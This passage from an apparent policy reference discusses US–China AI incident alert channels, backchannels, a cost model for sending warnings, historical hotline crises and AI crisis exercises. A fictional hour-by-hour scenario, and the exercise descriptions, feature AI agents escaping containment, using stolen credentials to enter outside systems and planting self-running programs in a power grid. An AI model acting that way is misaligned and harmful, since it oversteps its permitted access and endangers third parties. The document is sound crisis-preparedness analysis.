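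Some of this secrecy would be sensible. Publishing a telephone number would invite hoaxes, and publishing the exact trigger would show an attacker how to stay below it. But the governments could reveal that the channel is staffed 24 hours a day and regularly passes tests, since neither fact would help anyone misuse it. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the arrangement is being kept confidential or is still unfinished.

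The lack of an agreed trigger for sending a notice is probably the most important gap. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice. He also thinks they lack a common understanding of how to respond, which could lead one of them to mistake a technical fault for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The duty officers could first practise with invented incidents, which would expose no company's secrets and would soon show whether both sides classify them the same way.

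Another weakness is that the dialogue is part of the trade talks. The Treasury and China's commerce ministry have direct access to senior leaders, which helped them reach an agreement, but neither is an obvious choice to analyse hostile network traffic at night. If the incident channel stays within the trade talks, a tariff dispute could also interrupt it. The governments could avoid this by letting trade officials keep the dialogue while their cyber agencies run the alerts.

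### Proposals for going further

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure crisis channel with China on 7 October, less than two weeks after the two governments announced their own. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that she would model it on the Cold War hotline to Moscow. It would carry messages about a major malfunction, loss of control over an autonomous system, or another serious incident that threatened either country's security.

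Her list of triggers is broad but more specific than anything the two governments have published. The proposal is part of a six-point framework that has no legal force and also calls for sharing information about serious incidents with allies. Congress could give the existing channel a budget for permanent staff and a duty to report on tests, both of which a presidential agreement lacks, but it could not oblige China to answer.

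In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), published as the Washington summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking". The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system that could help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Such a system could serve as a backup if an emergency damaged ordinary networks, but it would be of little use unless officials had already agreed what to send over it.

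Wilkinson and colleagues make the most developed case for preparing early. They argue that governments may accept serious AI rules only after a crisis, when they will have no time to design institutions and must use those that already exist. Their main example is the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world. Technical experts could coordinate much of the response through existing contacts, without waiting for political leaders to negotiate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, governments argued about the origin of the disease and who was to blame, and no adequate system of international coordination emerged.

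They propose drafting agreements and "red lines" in advance, practising with crisis exercises, and connecting experts as well as diplomats. They consider large multilateral meetings too slow for an emergency but useful for agreeing on a common vocabulary that officials can later use in private. Countries such as Singapore and Switzerland could offer neutral venues.

The argument overlooks that WannaCry was easier to handle partly because most governments could treat the attackers as a common enemy. An AI incident that began in an American laboratory and damaged a Chinese company would look more like the pandemic, with one country under suspicion and its officials reluctant to volunteer evidence. Contacts between experts would still help, but the experts might need their governments' permission to speak just when those governments were least willing to give it. A standing authorisation to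 share a short list of facts, such as addresses and times, would be more valuable than another workshop.

### Formal channels and backchannels

Officials can also communicate through a backchannel, an unpublicised line outside formal diplomacy. It might connect two national security advisers, or a company's security chief and a longtime contact in government.

A formal channel with staff on duty should be faster in a clear emergency, because people already know whom to call. A backchannel may be faster when the evidence is embarrassing or incomplete, because two people who trust each other can talk before their agencies have agreed on a text. But if one of them is unreachable, on a long flight for example, nobody can take the call in their place, because nobody else knows about the relationship.

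The main attraction of backchannels is deniability. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately assured the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and the White House kept the concession secret. A government could similarly say in private, "We think this may be one of our models," without formally admitting it. But the recipient may not be able to act on what it hears. An electricity company, for example, is unlikely to disconnect its computers because of an anonymous tip that the minister cannot discuss.

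Formal channels make it easier to hold governments and companies accountable. A dated message helps legislators and investigators establish when a government knew of a danger and what it did. With a backchannel, a company could choose a sympathetic official, play down the incident and later claim that it had informed the government. Staff who use a backchannel also take a personal risk, because their employer or the police may not accept that an unauthorised conversation with foreign officials was a safety measure. Part of this problem would be solved if the two sides made a brief written record within a day of the first conversation, which they could keep secret for some years.

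Neither publicised dialogues nor backchannels reliably survive a breakdown in relations. Publicised dialogues are easy to cancel in protest. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the two governments did not agree to resume them until November 2023. Backchannels attract less attention, but they end when an official retires, falls from favour or loses the other side's trust.

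Routine, low-profile technical exchanges may last longest. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep exchanging missile launch notices under a 1988 agreement. Both countries still wanted to avoid mistaking a test for an attack, and cancelling the notices would have gained Russia little publicity. An AI alert line between two cyber agencies, tested hourly and opened without a ministerial ceremony, would have some of the same protection against political cancellation.

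## Deciding when to use an emergency channel

An alert line that passes every hourly test can still fail if an official decides not to send the message. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher, told Lim and Kok that the alert system is easily achievable for both countries, and that the question is whether they will use it effectively. Someone at the developer has to decide whether to call the government, and an official then has to decide whether to call a rival country.

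### Reasons to call and reasons to stay silent

A developer has the strongest reason to call its government when it needs help it can't arrange itself, such as getting a foreign power company to check its own computers. It also has a reason to call if the victim will probably find out about the incident anyway. But the call may lead to a shutdown order, a lawsuit and bad headlines, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people outside the company. The call may also seem unnecessary to engineers who expect to fix the problem by morning. A legal duty to report helps only if the penalty is large enough to matter and the company thinks somebody might discover that it didn't report.

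A government should consider calling a rival about an AI incident when the effects may have crossed the border, when the rival could mistake them for an attack, when only the rival can stop them, or when the rival is certain to discover them.

Mistakes about intent can become dangerous within hours. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the United States nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring because an intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot's inaccurate answer. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that a software error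 was the cause, which is hard to explain for the first time during a crisis.

A warning also reveals that a developer's containment failed, and perhaps how. Victims may use the warning as an admission in court, and a hostile government may use it to justify sanctions. If officials learned about the danger by spying on a laboratory in the other country, the warning may expose their source. If the alarm is false, factory operators who disconnected their computers will be slower to act on the next one. A rival could also take advantage of the distraction a warning causes.

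### A simple model of the choice

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that a warning avoids if it is real, F the cost of a false alarm if it is not, and D the cost of disclosure, which the caller pays in either case. The expected gain from calling is

pB − (1 − p)F − D.

This is positive when p(B + F) is greater than F + D, so calling is worthwhile if p exceeds (F + D)/(B + F). With B = 100, F = 5 and D = 10, the threshold is 15/105, or about 14 per cent. If D rises to 40, the threshold is 45/105, or about 43 per cent. A government that is 30 per cent sure of the danger should therefore call when D is 10 but not when D is 40.

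| Situation | B | F | D | Call if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short message; caller expects little exploitation | 100 | 5 | 10 | 14% |
| Full account, or caller expects exploitation | 100 | 5 | 40 | 43% |
| Only addresses, times and a request | 100 | 5 | 2 | 7% |
| Short message; caller counts only a fifth of the harm avoided | 20 | 5 | 10 | 60% |
| Short message; recipient acts on half of warnings | 100 | 5 | 10 | 24% |
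| Full account; recipient acts on half of warnings | 100 | 5 | 40 | 81% |
| Full account; silence about a real danger costs the caller 80 | 100 | 5 | 40 | 24% |

(If the recipient acts on only a share a of warnings, the caller still pays D every time, so the threshold becomes (F + D/a)/(B + F). If silence about a real danger costs the caller an average of S, the threshold becomes (F + D)/(B + F + S).)

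A limited message format, approved in advance, lowers D directly because the sender doesn't have to decide under pressure how much to reveal about the model.

Governments could lower D further by promising not to use a warning as grounds for sanctions, publish it without consultation, or attack the weakness it describes. Nobody could enforce this promise, but a government that broke it would probably receive no more early warnings, which is a loss if it expects to need them. As with companies' incident reports, the promise should not stop victims from proving the same facts with other evidence.

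The fourth row of the table applies to developers as well as governments. A company that counts only a fifth of the harm it could prevent will often stay silent when the public would want it to call. Fines for silence and compensation for victims would bring the company's calculation closer to the public's.

Officials can also wait for better evidence, which the formula leaves out. Suppose an hour of checking would settle whether the danger is real but halve the harm that a warning could prevent. With D at 10, waiting has an expected gain of p × (50 − 10), or 40p. Calling immediately is better only if p is above 15/65, or 23 per cent. Between 14 and 23 per cent, calling immediately would be worthwhile, but waiting an hour would be better. If checking takes all night, the advantage of waiting soon disappears.

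The biggest omission is trust, which changes from one warning to the next. A government that sent a warning whenever p was just above 14 per cent would be wrong about six times in seven. Each warning might be sensible by itself, but after several false alarms the recipient would act less often, which would raise the threshold for the next warning. Stating the sender's confidence in the message would help, because a recipient can forgive a false alarm if the warning gave only a 20 per cent probability.

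The model also treats a government as one person. In practice, an official who calls may lose their career over an embarrassing admission, while one who stays silent may escape blame if nothing happens. Legislators may attack the president for helping a rival. A government might also send a false warning to make the other disconnect valuable computers, so the recipient needs evidence it can check for itself.

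### How governments have used the lines they had

It is easy to make the model fit a past episode by choosing suitable numbers. The record is also incomplete. Historians know about the calls governments made and the times someone discovered that a government had stayed silent, but they seldom know about dangers that passed unnoticed. Still, the cases show which of the downsides matter in practice.

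#### The Moscow line in 1967

Leaders first used the Moscow–Washington hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 19 messages between President Lyndon Johnson and Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin from 5 to 10 June 1967, plus a telegram that the Americans re-sent over the hotline.

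The exchange on 8 June comes closest to what an AI alert should do. Israeli forces had attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the United States sent aircraft to the ship. Soviet commanders could have concluded that America was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and the aircraft. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, considered this "a very successful use of the hot line". Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. In the model's terms, the warning might have prevented a war between the superpowers, and it disclosed little because Soviet ships were already watching the area.

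Johnson had also used the line to deny that American planes were fighting for Israel, telling Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet leadership asked the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes taking part, and the Soviet media stopped repeating the accusation. Johnson's denial worked because Kosygin could check it without relying on him. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept trying to refute the charge.

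The hotline had gone unused from 12 May to 4 June, while the crisis grew. Historians disagree about whether Moscow wanted peace in those weeks, but Simon and Simon find its general behaviour uncooperative. A better message format would have made little difference if Soviet leaders hoped to gain from the tension.

On 10 June, Kosygin used the line to threaten Soviet action, "including military", unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Johnson replied calmly, and the fighting soon ended. The model does not cover messages like Kosygin's, which raised the danger instead of reporting it. Simon and Simon consider hotlines poor channels for crisis negotiation, partly because they leave no time for information from slower sources. A KGB officer had instructions to find out informally how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but he had lunch with an American official too late to affect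 either side's decisions. An AI channel should probably be used for facts and requests, with demands made through diplomats.

#### The delay after Chernobyl

Soviet leaders were slow to disclose the 1986 Chernobyl accident partly because they did not understand it. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the first official report to the Politburo, the main Soviet decision-making body, said that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and that the nearby city did not need to be evacuated. A leader who believed this would have put p close to zero. A journalist later complained in a secret letter to the Central Committee that local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

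Two days later the Politburo knew much more. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* records the discussion. The head of the KGB noted that only a small circle of people knew about the accident. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to issue a statement quickly. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador in Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggested specially informing friendly countries that had bought Soviet reactors, and Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first. Nobody in the record proposes immediately warning every country in the cloud's path.

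Kyiv Post reports that staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant had already discovered high radioactivity that morning, without knowing where it came from. The Soviet government had therefore gained about two days through secrecy and lost much of its credibility. Once discovery is certain, most of D is no longer a reason for silence, because the government will incur it anyway.

The fear of exploitation had some basis, though. The National Security Archive also describes a memo by Jack Matlock, a member of President Reagan's staff. He warned against exploiting the Soviet failure too much because this might alienate Europeans and push Gorbachev into a corner, but he thought "there are ways we can capitalize on this indirectly". A government that promises not to exploit warnings will have to restrain officials who think this way, including moderate ones.

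#### The warning to Russia in 2016

The cyber hotline that the United States and Russia set up in 2013 carried its first warning when Russia interfered in the 2016 American election. The Senate Intelligence Committee lists at least five direct warnings to the Russian government, including one over the hotline. President Obama confronted President Putin in person on 5 September. CyberScoop dates the hotline message to 31 October, eight weeks later and eight days before the vote.

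The committee knew of eight messages on the line, four from each side, only three of them substantive. Moscow denied any connection with the hacking and said that it had suffered some of the same activity. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, saw using the line as a way to answer Russia's frequent complaint that Washington was not using the official channels, not as an escalation. Lawfare quotes an American official who gave another reason: "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging."

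James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said afterwards that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". The hotline may have contributed, but so may the public accusation on 7 October and the private threats. Russia may also have already done what it wanted. The case suggests that a technical channel adds little when the recipient is responsible for the problem. If an AI alert effectively accuses the other government, that government will probably deny responsibility, even if the technical details are correct.

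#### Calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea and landed on the island of Hainan. China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, heard the news at about eight o'clock on a Sunday morning in Beijing. ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, says he immediately sought a meeting at the foreign ministry but found nobody there. Prueher recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days* that the ministry was not accepting American phone calls.

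In February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin after American forces shot down an alleged Chinese spy balloon. The Standard's *'It just rang'* quotes the ministry as saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Lim and Kok add that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

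Round-the-clock staffing should prevent calls from going unanswered because no official is available, but it does not address deliberate refusals. A government may refuse a call because the official who answers may have to state a position before the leadership has agreed on one. Answering can also be misread, and taking Austin's call might have looked like accepting the shootdown. A rule that an acknowledgement means only "we have received this" would reduce these risks, but it could not force a ministry to respond if it was staying silent to make a point.

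Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University tells Lim and Kok that the proposed AI mechanism doesn't require strategic trust, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. Shared vulnerabilities are a good reason to set up the mechanism, but the older cases suggest they are a weaker reason to expect an answer when one country has just harmed or humiliated the other.

### What officials did in AI crisis exercises

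No government is known to have sent a rival an alert about a rogue AI system, so the closest evidence about that decision comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran from spring 2025. About 50 people, roughly a third of them current or former US government officials, played senior advisers to the American president. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

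The players' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise in case it also moved against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive. An early message is therefore valuable, because it would be difficult to ask Beijing for help after sending ships towards the Taiwan Strait.

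The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In all four exercises they said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and that a backchannel would be helpful if the two countries built it beforehand. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

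The exercise made the decision easier in one respect, because in the second half the organisers told the players who was responsible. Real officials might never get such a clear answer. All the players were advising the American side, so the results don't show whether Beijing would reply.

In simulated cyberattacks, European officials had trouble deciding whether they faced a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' own government had funded and promoted its developer. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.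 They could not independently assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

The government's support for the developer made disclosure harder, because acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it. The players also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted countries or broadly, including with potential adversaries. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence, which supports the short message in the model. They suggested using public funding and purchasing to press developers for more information. A government could make a 24-hour alert duty a condition of its contracts without waiting for a new law.

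Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments define the triggers for their crisis powers in advance and keep them subject to democratic accountability. Predefined triggers would have spared the European players some of their debate. But a trigger written for one kind of incident may not fit another, so a duty officer should also be free to send a low-confidence notice when no trigger quite applies.

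American agencies have practised with the companies as well. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour exercise in June 2024 with more than 50 experts from companies, the US government and international government offices. They practised passing information about an AI security incident between government and industry, but the organisers did not reveal the scenario. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise followed, and the lessons were to go into a playbook for handling such incidents jointly. The playbook should help when a developer calls its own government, but it may not help with a call to a rival.

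A smaller simulation in April 2025 began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events. He doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. He is probably right about a complete manual, but a list of who calls whom in the first three hours is more manageable.

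### An invented incident, hour by hour

The following case is fictional and assumes that the channel is working. It begins at 20:00 on a winter Saturday in Washington, which is 09:00 on Sunday in Beijing.

At 20:00, a monitor at an American developer reports that agents in an internal research job are connecting to outside computers. An engineer confirms the connections and halts the job at 20:12. The model stops producing output within a minute, but the engineer doesn't yet know what it did before that.

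**20:40.** The logs show that the agents used a stolen password to enter the systems of a company in Singapore that manages computers remotely for customers in several countries. They reached 60 machines through the company and tried to install a small program on each. The program restarts its machine at 05:00 Washington time to conceal its activity. It needs no further instructions from the model, so halting the agents has not stopped it.

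**21:05.** The developer's lawyers want to investigate until morning. But the company cannot contact all the machines' owners, and the owners will notice the restarts. The security chief has standing permission to call the government and does so. The duty officer at the cyber agency calls back on a registered number and brings in an engineer from the AI safety institute.

**21:30.** The company stops every research job that gives tools to the same model, which delays perhaps a tenth of its research. The public service, which uses a different model, keeps running because nothing suggests it is involved and hospitals depend on it. The duty officer accepts this provided the company searches the service's logs for the same behaviour.

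**22:00.** Two of the 60 machines belong to an electricity company in southern China. Engineers have checked ten machines elsewhere, and the installation had failed on nine of them. If each Chinese machine independently has the same one-in-ten chance of having the program, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

One American official now wants to send Beijing a full explanation. Another wants to say nothing, because the message would admit that an American AI system had entered China's electricity network. The officials weigh the possible harms as the model does, so a full account is worth sending above a probability of 43 per cent and a short notice above 14 per cent. At the current estimate of 19 per cent, they should send the short notice. Waiting would improve the estimate but could not settle the question, because only the electricity company can examine its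 machines.

**At 22:30**, the notice goes to Beijing with the two addresses, the time of the expected restart and a request to isolate the machines. It says the sender has found no sign of human direction and estimates about a one-in-five chance that a program is active. The White House also tells its military commanders, so that they do not misread any sudden Chinese defensive measures.

**22:42.** The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message and confirms it by the second route. At 23:50 the electricity company disconnects both machines and finds the program on one. Beijing asks whether the same agents reached any other Chinese computers. The developer says it has found none in its logs but has not finished searching. This is less reassuring than "no", but safer if another affected machine turns up later.

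**05:00.** The restart time passes without a power cut. The two duty officers agree to exchange updates every six hours instead of every hour. Investigators on both sides keep copies of the program and compare their hashes.

By **Tuesday**, the developer has cancelled the stolen passwords, closed the gap in its containment and rebuilt the affected machines. It tests the repair with an older model while engineers from the AI safety institute watch. It then restarts 1 per cent of the jobs, with a person watching each, and increases the number only after a day without a new alarm. Washington tells Beijing about the restart several hours beforehand, because the first unusual connection from the same company could otherwise look like a second attack.

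#### If Beijing does not answer

Suppose that nobody acknowledges the notice by 22:45. The duty officer in Washington still has more than six hours before the restart.

| Washington time | Next step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22:45 | Send the same text by the backup route | The first route may have failed |
| 23:00 | Ring the Chinese embassy and the US embassy's contacts in Beijing | Somebody may be able to wake or find the right official |
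| 23:15 | Send the addresses to China's national cyber response team | Engineers may act on a technical notice while the ministries stay silent |
| 23:30 | Ask the Singapore company to block its own connection to the two machines | This needs no permission from Beijing, though it will not remove a program already there |
| 01:00 | Reconsider a public warning | New evidence may justify the greater disclosure |

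By 01:00 the Singapore company has checked ten machines of the same type as the two in China and found the program on four. The chance that it is on at least one of the Chinese machines is now 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, which is above the 43 per cent threshold for a costly disclosure. The US cyber agency therefore publishes a description of the program, the restart time and instructions for removing it, without naming the electricity company. Chinese engineers can read it even if their government never replies.

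The public warning also alerts hackers that some machines are vulnerable, and journalists will soon ask which laboratory was responsible. These drawbacks are the reason to try the private routes first. If the estimate had stayed at 19 per cent, Washington would have done better to keep calling.

American officials should not enter the Chinese machines to remove the program. Doing so might prevent a power cut, but Chinese defenders would see a second intrusion from the United States, this time by the government. Officials also should not conclude from the silence that Beijing is preparing to retaliate, since the right office may be empty, as in 2001. The duty officer should keep sending updates at the promised times, so that whoever reads the first message can see what has happened since.
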